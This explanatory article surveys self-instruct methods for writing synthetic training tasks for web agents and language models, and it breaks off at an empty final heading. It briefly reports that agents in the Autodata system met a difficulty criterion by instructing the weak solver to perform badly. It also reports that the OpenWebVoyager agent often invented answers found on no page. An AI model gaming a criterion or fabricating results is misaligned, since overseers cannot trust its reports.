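# Self-instruct generation of synthetic tasks for training AI agents, and how much task diversity and difficulty matter

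## Why are agents trained on tasks written by a model?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions in software. It clicks, types or calls a tool, observes the result, and chooses the next action. A web agent does this in a browser. People might ask it to find a hotel, compare two products or fill in a form. Each written request is called a task, or a "query" in many papers on web agents.

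Agents improve largely through practice, which requires a supply of tasks. Language models learned to write from the large amount of text already on the internet. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fara-7B* that there is no comparable record of how people use computers. They trained Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft, on tasks written by language models. Many other groups now do the same, often using the self-instruct method, in which a model sees a few earlier tasks and writes new ones.

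### One task through the loop

For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write sample tasks to give their human task-writers ideas. One sample, for the American Airlines site, asks for a round trip from New York to London that leaves on 15 December, returns on 22 December and costs under $800. The request doesn't say which buttons or menus to use, and someone can check afterwards whether its conditions were met.

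An agent then attempts the task. In *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the agent receives a screenshot with the clickable elements numbered, writes a short thought, and issues one action, such as typing "London" into the destination box. The browser carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent gives an answer or reaches the limit of fifteen steps. A trajectory is the record of observations and actions from one attempt. The successful flight trajectories for Fara-7B averaged about 21 actions, against about five for tasks that came from exploring ordinary web pages. Awadallah and colleagues halt the agent before any step that is hard to reverse, so the flight trajectories end before the purchase.

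A verifier, which is a program or a model, now decides whether the attempt succeeded. Outside programs can't inspect a live airline site's database, so a language model usually judges the attempt. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a judge that lists the task's requirements (here two cities, two dates and a price limit), selects the relevant screenshots, and then decides whether the agent succeeded. It agreed with human judges about 85% of the time. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, the successor to Fara-7B, keep a trajectory only if it passes three verifiers. One checks correctness, another looks for wasted actions, and the third checks that the agent consulted the user where it should have.

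Of the attempts at flight tasks for Fara-7B, 84% ended in an error. The verifiers accepted only 3%, which became training data for the model.

### What training needs from a task

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, here the thoughts and actions in the accepted trajectories. A stronger model, the teacher, usually makes the attempts. Each step of a trajectory becomes one example, so a 21-action flight search gives 21. The student model receives the request, the history so far and the latest screenshots, and training raises the probability of the thought and action that the teacher produced at that point. A task is useful only if the teacher completes it at least once and the verifier can recognise that it did. Attempts at a task the teacher can't complete cost money and yield no examples. The student must also be able to copy the solution. In the Fara-1.5 work, Awadallah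 and colleagues therefore forbid the teacher to skip a site's search forms by composing a complex URL, because smaller models find this hard to reproduce.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, using a reward for success. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version. The agent attempts a task on a live site, and a judge compares the attempt with a list of criteria written for that task. The reward is 1 if the attempt meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of the actions in the successful attempts and ignores the failures.

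A widely used alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. As Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, set it out, attempt $i$ receives the score

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (A small constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.) Suppose an agent tries the London flight five times and succeeds once. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the success scores +2 and each failure −0.5. Training makes the actions in the first more likely and those in the others less so. If all five attempts fail, or all five succeed, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero, and the comparison gives no signal.

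Unlike imitation, that arithmetic requires tasks near the limit of what the agent can currently do. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) therefore runs at least five attempts at each candidate task and keeps the tasks whose outcomes vary. In *MAG* (2026), an agent trained on live sites never reached a first success on most tasks, and ten training runs with plain GRPO brought no sustained gain. Li and colleagues observe that the difficulty of a fixed data set stays the same while the model improves, so the model soon learns little from material that suited it at the start. This favors producing tasks continually, which is much easier for a model than for a team of annotators.

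Many projects use both methods. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tunes an agent on successful trajectories, then applies reinforcement learning to the steps where the agent still goes wrong. The agent in *OpenWebVoyager* (2024) starts with imitation, then goes through repeated rounds of exploration and retraining on new tasks.

### Task, trajectory and environment

"Synthetic data" for agents can mean tasks, trajectories, or environments, and papers often produce more than one of these at once. *PhoneWorld* (2026) defines a task as a goal in words, a starting state, a limit on the number of steps, and a verifier. A trajectory is what one agent did on one attempt, so a single task can have many trajectories, good and bad. The environment is the software in which the agent acts, and it determines which actions are possible and what follows from each. The airline's website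 existed before anybody wrote the London request, and it could support thousands of other requests.

*BehaviorPilot* (2026) uses verified trajectories for supervised training, while reinforcement learning needs the tasks themselves, with working environments and verifiers. A verified trajectory for Fara-7B cost about $1. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) paid about $0.04 each for much shorter trajectories for practising a single interaction, such as setting a filter. But first they had to build MiniWeb, a collection of 65 artificial websites, which took six part-time annotators and a coding agent roughly a month. Artificial sites let an agent practise actions that would be unsafe on real ones, such as sending an email, and let researchers check success in the site's own database.

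To find out whether better tasks make better agents, researchers have to separate the effect of the tasks from the effects of other changes. The 9-billion-parameter version of Fara-1.5 scored 29.3 percentage points higher than Fara-7B on one test of live websites, but Microsoft's researchers had changed the teacher, the verifiers, the environments and the way they proposed tasks. The gain reflects all of these changes together, so it doesn't show how much the new tasks contributed.

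### The main tests

Four collections of tasks recur as tests of web agents, and some also supply examples for task generators. Two of them use live websites.

- Mind2Web, from Deng and colleagues, has 2,350 tasks that paid workers wrote for 137 real websites; the agent meets the sites as saved snapshots, not live.
- WebArena, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, introduced, has 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository; researchers host the copies themselves, so it is not live either.
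- WebVoyager, from He and colleagues, has 643 tasks, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo, on 15 live sites that include Google Flights.
- Online-Mind2Web, from Xue and colleagues, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites.

Each arrangement has drawbacks. With snapshots, the agent can only follow the path that a person recorded. Self-hosted copies allow free exploration and reset to the same state each time, but full copies of modern sites are hard to build, so there are few. Zhou and colleagues still preferred them to live sites, where changing content and CAPTCHAs make results hard to compare over time. Live sites are closest to real use, but the correct answers to questions about them can change. Only 22.3% of the questions from He and colleagues had a stable reference answer, and they give flight prices as an example of an answer that changes.

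The two live tests also differ a good deal in difficulty. Xue and colleagues tried a very simple agent that searches Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample from WebVoyager and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

### Why people cannot write enough of them

Agents are trained on model-written tasks mainly because people can't carefully write and check enough of them. Cost is the usual explanation, but the fee per task is small. Deng and colleagues paid $0.80 for each approved task and its demonstration, or under $2,000 for all of Mind2Web. That is no more per item than Fara-7B's model-generated trajectories. But they also screened every proposed task, checked every demonstration, and corrected 390 descriptions. For MiniWeb, six annotators took three months to produce 369 tasks, and the first author then reviewed every one. By comparison, Fara-7B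 trained on 145,000 trajectories, and WebGym contains nearly 300,000 tasks. At MiniWeb's pace, the same six people would need about 98 years to produce 145,000 tasks. Writing alone would go faster, since they also demonstrated each task and marked up its steps, but 145,000 is almost 400 times MiniWeb's total.

Existing task sets also leave out some kinds of interaction. Pham-Dinh and colleagues had a model label the interactions required by 15,700 tasks from WebArena, WebVoyager, Mind2Web and WebShop, a simulated online store. Of about 52,000 labels, 0.3% involved dragging, and none involved drawing, uploading a file or editing a spreadsheet cell. When they tested ten agents on MiniWeb, dragging and gestures were the weakest skill for every agent, with an average success rate of 12.4%, against 38.0% for the next weakest skill. They suspect that the agents had too little practice at it, which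 is plausible, although the comparison by itself does not establish the cause. Having a model write the tasks does not automatically fill these gaps because, as they note, a pipeline that starts from existing material inherits its coverage.

Web tasks also go out of date as websites change. When Xue and colleagues rechecked 650 tasks from Mind2Web about two years after its release, 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference solution. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing about 48 WebVoyager tasks that no longer worked and giving about 50 others new dates. Travel requests age especially badly because they often name dates that pass. Tasks written by a model also go stale, but a model can write the replacements cheaply. For Fara-1.5, Microsoft's researchers had to refresh 270 of the 609 tasks in a test they had generated for Fara-7B.

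### Feasible, new and hard

Whether a generated task is worth practising on depends on several properties that are easy to run together.

A task has to be feasible, meaning that an agent can complete it in the environment as it is. ChatGPT's list of sample tasks includes a request for a one-way flight to Los Angeles with a return date five days later, which no ticket can satisfy. In developing Fara-7B, Awadallah and colleagues found that without explicit criteria, up to 29% of proposed tasks were impossible to complete or to check, including flight bookings with no destination. Feasibility also depends on the setup. In the Fara-1.5 work, a bare request to book a flight is a legitimate task because the agent can ask a simulated user for the missing details.

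A task is new to the extent that it differs from those already in the set. Changing London to Paris and December to March in a task produces a near-duplicate that is feasible but probably requires the same clicks. But wording is an imperfect guide to how much tasks differ. The 812 tasks in WebArena come from 241 templates whose names and values can be swapped, and Zhou and colleagues point out that two tasks from one template can still require different sequences of actions.

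Difficulty has no single measure. Xue and colleagues count the steps a person needs, and call a task easy at five or fewer and hard at eleven or more. Bai and colleagues count the separate facts that a correct result must satisfy, so each added condition on the flight makes the task harder by definition. Other studies use the pass rate, the share of attempts that a particular agent completes. This is closest to what GRPO needs, but it also depends on many things other than the task. Fara-7B's success rate rose from 3% to 11% on flights and from 9% to 35% on buying a single item when it worked through Browserbase, a browser-hosting service, presumably because the service reduces how often sites block automated visitors.

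When an agent fails every attempt at a task, the pass rate doesn't show whether the task is impossible or just too hard for the current agent. GRPO gets no signal from either kind of task, but only the second is worth keeping for later. Telling them apart requires evidence beyond that agent's own attempts, such as a person or a stronger agent completing the task once.

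## How does the self-instruct method work?

Self-instruct was first used to teach language models to follow written instructions, without websites or tools. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had learned only to continue text, so it often rambled when given a request. To fix this, OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on human annotations and data from its users, which produced InstructGPT. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used far less human writing. They had GPT-3 write new tasks and answer them, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results.

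### The original loop

A task here consists of an instruction and one or more instances. For example, if the instruction is to sort a list in ascending order, an instance is a particular list (the input) and its sorted version (the correct output). Some instructions, such as a request for exercises to do at home, need no input.

The loop starts with a pool of 175 seed tasks, which Wang and colleagues wrote with their labmates. In each round, a program draws six human-written instructions from the pool and, for variety, two that GPT-3 generated in earlier rounds. It puts these eight in a numbered list under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list, and the program cuts it off at Task 16, so one prompt yields up to seven new instructions.

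GPT-3 then writes instances for each new instruction. The best order for writing the input and output depends on the kind of task, so GPT-3 first identifies whether the instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers, such as labelling a review positive or negative. It does this using a second prompt, which contains 31 worked examples, 12 of them classification tasks. For other tasks, GPT-3 writes the input first and then the output. That order produced lopsided data for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. For classification tasks, it therefore writes the possible labels first, and then an input to fit each label.

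A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. Simpler rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 couldn't process, and instructions that are too long or too short. Other rules remove duplicate instances, instances that give different outputs for the same input, and outputs that merely repeat the input.

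```
pool = 175 human-written seed tasks
repeat until there are enough tasks:
    examples = 6 human-written + 2 generated instructions from pool
    candidates = model continues the numbered list of examples
    for each candidate:
        if ROUGE-L(candidate, any instruction in pool) >= 0.7: reject
        if it breaks a keyword or length rule: reject
        if model labels it a classification task:
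            model writes the labels, then an input for each label
        else:
            model writes an input (if needed), then the output
        remove duplicate, conflicting or malformed instances
        add the task to pool
fine-tune the same model on the generated tasks
```

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The instruction and input form the prompt, and the model learns to produce the output. Wang and colleagues varied the prompt layout, for example by sometimes leaving out the label "Input:", so that the model would not depend on one format.

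### What GPT-3 wrote

The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. About 11,600 of the instructions were classification tasks. Generating the data cost around $600, and fine-tuning on it cost another $338.

GPT-3 was evidently much better at generating instructions than at carrying them out. One of the paper's authors checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance of each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input was appropriate in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. All three were valid in only 54%.

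In one faulty example, the instruction asks which of several job candidates has the highest salary, but the input gives only rows of unexplained numbers, and the output is "Highest salary". Like a request to book a flight with no destination, this instruction reads well, but nobody could complete it. Another instruction, "What is your salary?", has a few lines of Python code as its answer. The filter could not catch either fault because its rules concern wording, length and repetition.

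Wang and colleagues argue that even flawed examples are useful, because most have the right format or are partly correct. This argument is plausible for a model that hasn't yet learned what an answer looks like. It applies less well to agents, which gain little from a well-formatted attempt to make an impossible booking.

### What the training achieved

The main test used 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language-processing tasks, with 100 instances of each. The score is again ROUGE-L, which here measures how closely the model's answer matches a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100, not the percentage of correct answers. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before the training and 39.9 after it. InstructGPT-001, the first of OpenAI's InstructGPT models in the comparison, scored 40.8. GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 50,000 examples from an existing set of human-made training data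 scored 37.9.

Starting from 175 tasks written by a few people, the method produced a model that almost matched one OpenAI had built with private user data and paid annotation. This result explains why the method spread, though the models are long obsolete.

However, some of the 33-point gain must reflect the model learning to give an answer and then stop. GPT-3 scored so low before fine-tuning partly because it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop after answering. A further experiment supports this explanation. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on subsets of different sizes, scores on Super-NaturalInstructions levelled off after only some hundreds of instructions.

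For a second test, Wang and colleagues wrote 252 new tasks closer to everyday use, such as drafting emails, and rated the answers themselves without seeing which model had produced each one. More data helped for longer on this test, with improvement continuing until about 16,000 instructions and then nearly stopping. Counting answers with minor flaws as acceptable, the fully trained model was about 5 percentage points behind InstructGPT-001. InstructGPT-002 and 003 did better still.

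Improving the answers helped even after adding tasks had mostly stopped helping. Wang and colleagues kept all the instructions and inputs but had InstructGPT-003 rewrite the answers. GPT-3 trained on this version did 10 percentage points better on the 252 tasks, so the original data set's main weakness was apparently its answers.

### Teaching itself or teaching a weaker model

In the main experiment, a single model wrote the tasks, answered them and was then trained on both. When its answers were replaced with those of InstructGPT-003, it was being trained on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation.

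*Alpaca* (2023), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), applied distillation to the whole process. Starting from the same 175 seed tasks, text-davinci-003 (also called InstructGPT-003) wrote both the new tasks and the answers. CRFM then trained a separate model, Meta's LLaMA, on them. Generating the 52,000 tasks cost less than $500.

Both arrangements are called self-instruct, but they support different conclusions. A model trained on its own answers gets no examples it could not already produce, so any improvement has to come from drawing out abilities it already has or from a filter that keeps its better answers. A model trained on a stronger model's answers may improve simply by copying them, so its progress doesn't show that a model can improve by training on its own answers. This applies to Alpaca and to agents trained to imitate a stronger model's trajectories.

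Wang and colleagues suspected that self-teaching might work best for large models. Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE-AF*, tried it with three small ones: LLaMA 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. They kept the seeds, the six-and-two sampling and the 0.7 threshold, and added reinforcement learning to the stage at which the model writes inputs and outputs. The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ was

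$$r(x,y) = 0.0078\,\mathrm{Rew} - 0.4421\,\mathrm{Und} + 0.3212\,\mathrm{Nat} + 0.1520\,\mathrm{Coh} - 0.0274$$

where Rew is the score from a model of human preferences, and Und, Nat and Coh are automatic ratings of how understandable, natural and coherent the text is. Understandability counts against a response because Roy and colleagues treat text that is harder to understand as more complex, which they want. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. No term directly checks whether an answer is correct.

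Roy and colleagues report that their method beat plain self-instruct on 64% to 66% of the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, depending on the model. But with 15,000 instructions, the three models' average scores rose by only 0.12 to 0.17 points on the 100-point scale, for instance from 6.04 to 6.16 for the smaller LLaMA. With 5,000 instructions, the larger LLaMA did slightly worse with reinforcement learning than without it. All the scores were between 5.7 and 6.7, far below the 39.9 that GPT-3 had reached. Yet an audit of the generated data found 90% to 95% of the instructions valid and 58% to 65% of the outputs acceptable, against 92% and 58% in the original audit. A data set can therefore do well in an audit even when the model trained on it performs poorly, though differences between the models and test set-ups could account for much of the gap in scores.

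A larger model does not always write better training tasks. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (Hui, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a related technique, instruction evolution, in which a model rewrites existing tasks to make them more complex. The study compared tasks written by models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with tasks written by models of 70 or 72 billion, and had one fixed large model answer all of them, so that only the tasks differed. Training on the smaller models' tasks usually gave better results. Llama-3-8B scored 11.4% on a test of competition mathematics after training on tasks from the small Llama model, and 7.6% after training on tasks from the large one. On a coding test, the scores were 48.2% and 43.9%. In one exception, when Qwen models wrote the tasks, Llama-3-8B did better in competition mathematics after training on the large model's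 tasks.

Hui and colleagues attribute the smaller models' advantage to variety. The larger models more often put high probability on a single next word, so their rewrites covered a narrower range. But by the third round of rewriting, another model rated nearly 70% of the smaller models' general instructions "very hard", and the student got worse at following instructions and writing code. These results suggest choosing the model that writes the tasks separately from the one that answers them. Strength matters for answers, as the 10-point gain from InstructGPT-003 shows, but it is a less reliable guide to which model should write the tasks.

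### Starting from documents

The original loop gives the model only other tasks to work from. An alternative is to base each task on existing material. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took passages that people had written on the web and had a model infer a request that each passage might answer. For example, cooking directions could become the answer to a request for the recipe.

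Li and colleagues began with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA on these pairs in reverse, with the answer as the prompt and the instruction as the output, so that it could propose an instruction for any passage. It wrote instructions for 502,133 passages. A second version of LLaMA, trained on the pairs in the usual direction, then rated each new pair on a five-point scale. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the best pairs, had the improved model rate all the candidates again, and trained the final model on the pairs it rated highest. The strictest threshold kept 41,821 pairs, about one in twelve.

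Adding more selected pairs kept improving the results, but training on unselected pairs brought no improvement, however many there were. Training on the selected pairs alone was no better than training on the human-written seeds alone, but combining the two worked much better than using only the seeds.

The largest version of the original LLaMA, trained this way, won 83.7% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, as judged by GPT-4. A model of the same size trained on about 9,000 human-written examples from the same source as the seeds won 71.8%. No stronger model wrote any of the training data, so this is a better example of a model improving itself than Alpaca. However, the new knowledge came from the people who wrote the web text, while the model matched requests to that text and picked the good matches.

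Li and colleagues also measured how quickly different data sets paid off as they grew. For each one, they fitted the win rate $w$ of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $C$ is a constant. A larger $\alpha$ means that each increase in data buys more improvement. It was 6.95 for backtranslation, 4.43 for the human-written Open Assistant data and 1.99 for Alpaca. Distilled data could also do well: a set made by instruction evolution, with answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, reached 5.69. So the mere presence of a stronger teacher doesn't determine how useful a data set is.

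### Reasoning before writing

Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 write each new instruction straight after the examples. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) has the model reason first; "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. For open-ended requests, the model reads two seed tasks, lists what they have in common, makes a plan, and then writes a new task. For mathematics and science, it writes a question of similar difficulty and works through the solution to get a target answer.

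A filter then checks each target. The model sees only the finished question and solves it several times. If the most common answer differs from the target, the program discards the question. Yu and colleagues call this answer consistency. It removes questions with wrong targets, but also some correct questions that are too hard for the model to solve reliably.

They tested the method by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B, a further-trained version of the same model, wrote the questions and answers. The scores below are averages over three mathematics tests and one science test. Each unfiltered set had 5,000 questions, and the filter left 2,926.

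| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.1 |
| Questions and answers both written without reasoning | 42.7 |
| Questions written without reasoning, answers with it | 49.5 |
| Questions and answers both written with reasoning | 53.0 |
| The same, after the answer-consistency filter | 57.2 |

Before filtering, reasoning added 10.3 points, of which 6.8 came from reasoning about the answers and 3.5 from reasoning while writing the questions. The answers written without reasoning were very poor, and the consistency filter kept only 646 of the 5,000. Wrong answers directly harm GRPO training, because the model is rewarded for matching them.

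In another experiment, the untrained student, Qwen3-4B-Base, supplied the target answers. Questions written with reasoning then led to a score of 42.5, against 42.2 for questions written without it. Filtering widened the difference, but the best scores were only 44.6 and 42.9. Much of the method's benefit therefore depended on a more capable model providing the answers. By the distinction above, the procedure lies somewhere between self-teaching and distillation, although Yu and colleagues call it self-training, and the student and the more capable model share a size and a starting point. In agent training, the verifier has much the same role as the target answer, so an unreliable verifier could waste good tasks in a similar way.

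For open-ended requests, which have no target answer, reasoning before writing made more difference. A Llama model trained on 5,000 requests from the full procedure averaged 53.9% in comparisons judged by other models, compared with 47.4% for ordinary self-instruct and 46.8% for requests from real users. A brief instruction to think first gave 46.6%, so the benefit seems to come from the more structured planning.

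### Testing each task on two models

Unlike the approach described so far, *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, uses the student's attempts to help decide which tasks are worth writing. In its system, called Agentic Self-Instruct, a main agent directs four language models. A challenger writes a task from a source document. A weak solver, the model that will later train on the data, attempts the task several times, as does a much stronger solver. A judge scores the attempts and explains what was wrong with the task. The main agent passes this feedback to the challenger, which tries again with a different approach. In related work on "self-challenging" agents, the challenger uses tools before proposing a task.

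In the first experiment, the system wrote questions about computer science papers. The large model Kimi-K2.6 was the main agent and the challenger, Qwen3.5-397B was the strong solver, and Qwen3.5-4B, about a hundredth of the strong solver's size, was the weak solver. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A question passed if the strong solver averaged at least 0.65 on the rubric, the weak solver averaged less than 0.5, and the difference was at least 0.2. Producing a passing question took 6.6 rounds on average. In four fifths of the failed rounds, the question was too easy, often because it asked for a general summary of the paper. Questions in later rounds increasingly asked about particular steps of an algorithm or details of an experiment.

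Kulikov and colleagues then trained one copy of the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 1,300 of these questions and another on 1,300 questions from CoT-Self-Instruct. On held-out questions from Agentic Self-Instruct, the untrained model scored 0.366, the CoT-Self-Instruct copy 0.500, and the Agentic Self-Instruct copy 0.632. The Agentic Self-Instruct copy also scored higher on held-out questions from CoT-Self-Instruct, 0.774 to 0.727.

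With legal documents, CoT-Self-Instruct had the opposite problem. Its questions were so hard that the weak solver often scored zero on every attempt, which left GRPO no differences in score to learn from. A judge without fixed thresholds decided whether each question suited the learner, and the loop made the questions easier. The weak solver's average rose from 0.159 to 0.283, and its scores varied more between attempts. On PRBench-Legal, an outside test of legal reasoning graded by GPT-5, the model trained on the loop's questions scored 0.441, compared with 0.377 for the copy trained on CoT-Self-Instruct data and 0.404 for the untrained 397-billion-parameter model. The same procedure thus corrected both questions that were too easy and questions that were too hard, which a general instruction to write harder questions could not have done.

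The comparisons hold the number of training questions equal, but not the work needed to produce them. Each accepted question took several rounds of writing, solving and judging, and the same effort might have produced many more ordinary questions. In the computer science experiment, Kimi-K2.6 also wrote the rubrics, supplied the training reward and graded the final test, so a model that had learned to write answers that Kimi-K2.6 scores highly would have had an advantage. The legal result is stronger evidence because GPT-5 graded the answers independently and the test came from a separate source.

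In a third experiment, on scientific reasoning, the system produced a small gain of 1.04 percentage points on an outside test, compared with a gain of 0.67 points for CoT-Self-Instruct. On the system's own held-out questions, about 55% of the answers that changed from wrong to right did so because the trained model had learned to be briefer and no longer ran out of space before finishing, which is useful but doesn't show better reasoning.

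Despite its name, Agentic Self-Instruct is an indirect form of distillation. The student trains on its own attempts and never copies the strong solver's answers, but much larger models choose its tasks and grade its work. Kulikov and colleagues then had a model revise the prompts in response to the system's failures, which raised the share of generated questions that met a similar set of criteria from 62.1% to 79.6%. One useful revision required that questions be impossible to answer without having read the paper. These percentages don't measure how much a student learned from the questions.

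A system that searches for tasks that meet a numerical criterion can meet it in unintended ways. Kulikov and colleagues found that agents created the required gap between the solvers by telling the weak solver to be weak, and had to restrict what the agents could change. Some accepted computer science questions depended on remembering specific experimental numbers from a paper. Such questions separate a strong model from a weak one but give the weak one little practice at reasoning.

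## How is self-instruct used to write tasks for web agents?

In the original self-instruct loop, GPT-3 wrote complete training examples, each with an instruction, an input and an output. For a web agent, a model can write the instruction, but the website takes the place of the input. The output is a trajectory, which doesn't exist until an agent attempts the task. The model can also easily write a sensible request that is impossible to complete, such as one that needs a product the shop doesn't stock or a filter the page doesn't have, and it can't detect the mistake from its example tasks.

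Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, had the model invent the website as well. In each round, they gave Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat, a large open model, two objectives from WebArena and two it had written earlier. It then wrote a new one for a different website, such as finding the nutrition facts for a salad at the restaurant chain Chili's. They discarded the objective if a sentence-similarity model scored it 0.70 or higher against an earlier one. Otherwise, Qwen outlined a solution and, for one step, made up the text of the page, the action that led there and the action to take next.

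Fine-tuning Qwen on these invented examples alone made it slightly worse. It completed 6.16% of WebArena's tasks, down from 7.14%, a difference of eight tasks. It also issued almost four times as many invalid actions as a copy trained on real pages. That copy learned from its own more plausible attempts at the WebArena tasks and reached 8.87%, while a copy trained on both kinds of data reached 9.36%. Since both copies had practised on the tasks they were later tested on, their gains don't show that they could handle new ones. All of these scores are low, given that an agent that immediately gives up on every task scores 4.68%. Still, the results from training on invented examples alone fit the worry that agents learn little about real pages from made-up ones.

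A model that can see the real page could write an answer along with the task. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) had a model browse websites and write such pairs, such as a request for the price of a basic subscription and the correct price. They instructed it to write tasks that take 3 to 20 steps and don't depend on the current time or the user's location. The agent's answer and last three screenshots had to be enough to judge success. They ruled out single clicks and requests for "last month's" revenue, which don't specify the month.

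This produced 128,000 tasks on real sites. The judge that scored attempts during training received only the request, the agent's response and the screenshots, not the proposed answer. Some tasks, such as changing a setting, have no short answer anyway. So for live websites, self-instruct mostly supplies requests, and researchers need another way to check whether an agent can complete them.

### The WebVoyager tasks

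WebVoyager built its 643 test tasks in three stages, with people checking the tasks. It used 15 websites that require neither a login nor a CAPTCHA.

1. They picked tasks from Mind2Web and rewrote them for five of the sites: Google Flights, Google Maps, Google Search, Booking and Wolfram Alpha.
2. GPT-4 Turbo saw samples of these tasks and wrote about 100 new ones over 20 rounds. He and colleagues checked each new task, rewrote it if necessary, and made sure that the answer was on the site. These tasks joined the pool, which then had human-checked seeds for every site.
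3. GPT-4 Turbo wrote further tasks from more varied samples of the pool. This time the new tasks went straight into the pool, though people still checked for repetition and for answers on the sites.

The second stage was needed because the rewritten Mind2Web tasks covered only a third of the sites, and requests about flights are poor examples for a model that has to write tasks for a recipe site or a code repository. He and colleagues also corrected a small batch of tasks before using it as examples, which kept early mistakes from spreading to later tasks. They ended up with more than 40 tasks per site, few of which were close matches when compared using a similarity model.

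A test needs this much care because an impossible task counts as a failure for every agent. In training, an impossible task usually just wastes attempts, so generated training tasks need much less human checking.

### OpenWebVoyager

Several of the same researchers took this step in *OpenWebVoyager*. Their agent was Idefics2, an open model with 8 billion parameters that reads text and images. They chose 48 websites, 15 from WebVoyager and 37 from Mind2Web, with four on both lists, and assembled 1,516 initial queries from four sources:

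- 516 came from Mind2Web's training data, with new dates for the travel requests.
- 300 came from self-instruct, 20 for each WebVoyager site, after a filter had removed queries that were too similar.
- 240 were easy queries that the researchers wrote themselves, five per site, which a person could complete in two to six steps.
- 460 came from users of an earlier project. The researchers had these start from a search engine, partly to show the agent that it could search the web when it got stuck.

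Self-instruct therefore supplied only a fifth of the initial queries. GPT-4o attempted all the initial queries, with a second try if it ran out of steps. The researchers kept 1,165 trajectories in which GPT-4o gave a final answer, whether right or wrong, and fine-tuned Idefics2 to imitate them.

In each of the three practice cycles that followed, self-instruct produced 480 new queries, ten per site. The agent attempted each query up to five times, stopping at the first attempt that GPT-4o judged successful. The researchers then mixed the successful trajectories with the initial ones and fine-tuned the agent again. They tested it on WebVoyager, on 112 new tasks for familiar Mind2Web sites, and on 106 tasks for six Mind2Web sites that it had never visited.

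| Agent | New queries solved in the cycle | WebVoyager | Mind2Web, familiar sites | Mind2Web, unseen sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | – | 19.9% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| After cycle 1 | 152 of 480 | 22.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| After cycle 2 | 205 of 480 | 22.7% | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| After cycle 3 | 207 of 480 | 25.8% | 19.6% | 10.4% |

The agent improved on all three tests, most clearly on familiar Mind2Web sites, where its successes rose from 7 to 22. On unseen sites they rose from 7 to 11, which is too few to say much about transfer. Results for individual sites fluctuated. On Apple's site, for example, the success rate fell from 20.9% to 11.6%, rose to 27.9%, and then returned to 20.9%.

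Of the 1,440 generated queries, 876 produced no training data because the agent never succeeded at them. The study doesn't show how many of these were impossible, though the researchers could have found out more by giving GPT-4o the failed queries.

Keeping only successes may also have taught the agent to stop too early. Its finished attempts on WebVoyager fell from an average of 6.5 steps to 5.5, and the researchers noticed that it often made up answers that hadn't appeared on any page. In the third cycle, it gave a final answer on 91.5% of first attempts, but only 18.8% of first attempts succeeded. The researchers suggest that shorter trajectories in one round encourage still shorter ones in the next, and propose varying task difficulty and trajectory length.

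They also tried collecting more trajectories from difficult sites, which they call difficulty-guided sampling. In the third cycle, they added trajectories for every site where the agent had solved fewer than 40% of the queries within five attempts. Without these additions, the agent scored 25.8% on WebVoyager. The score was about the same, 25.5%, when the agent made the extra attempts itself. When GPT-4o made them, the score rose to 27.4%, or ten more tasks than without the additions.

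That result suggests that an agent gains more from hard sites when a stronger model demonstrates what to do. But the Mind2Web results are mixed. On unseen sites, the agent's own extra attempts raised the score from 10.4% to 17.9%, and GPT-4o's raised it to 16.0%. On familiar sites, the agent's own attempts lowered the score from 19.6% to 16.1%. The researchers call the effect unstable. The method also measures difficulty by site, so it gives extra attention to easy queries on hard sites but not to hard queries on easy sites.

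### What did the new queries contribute?

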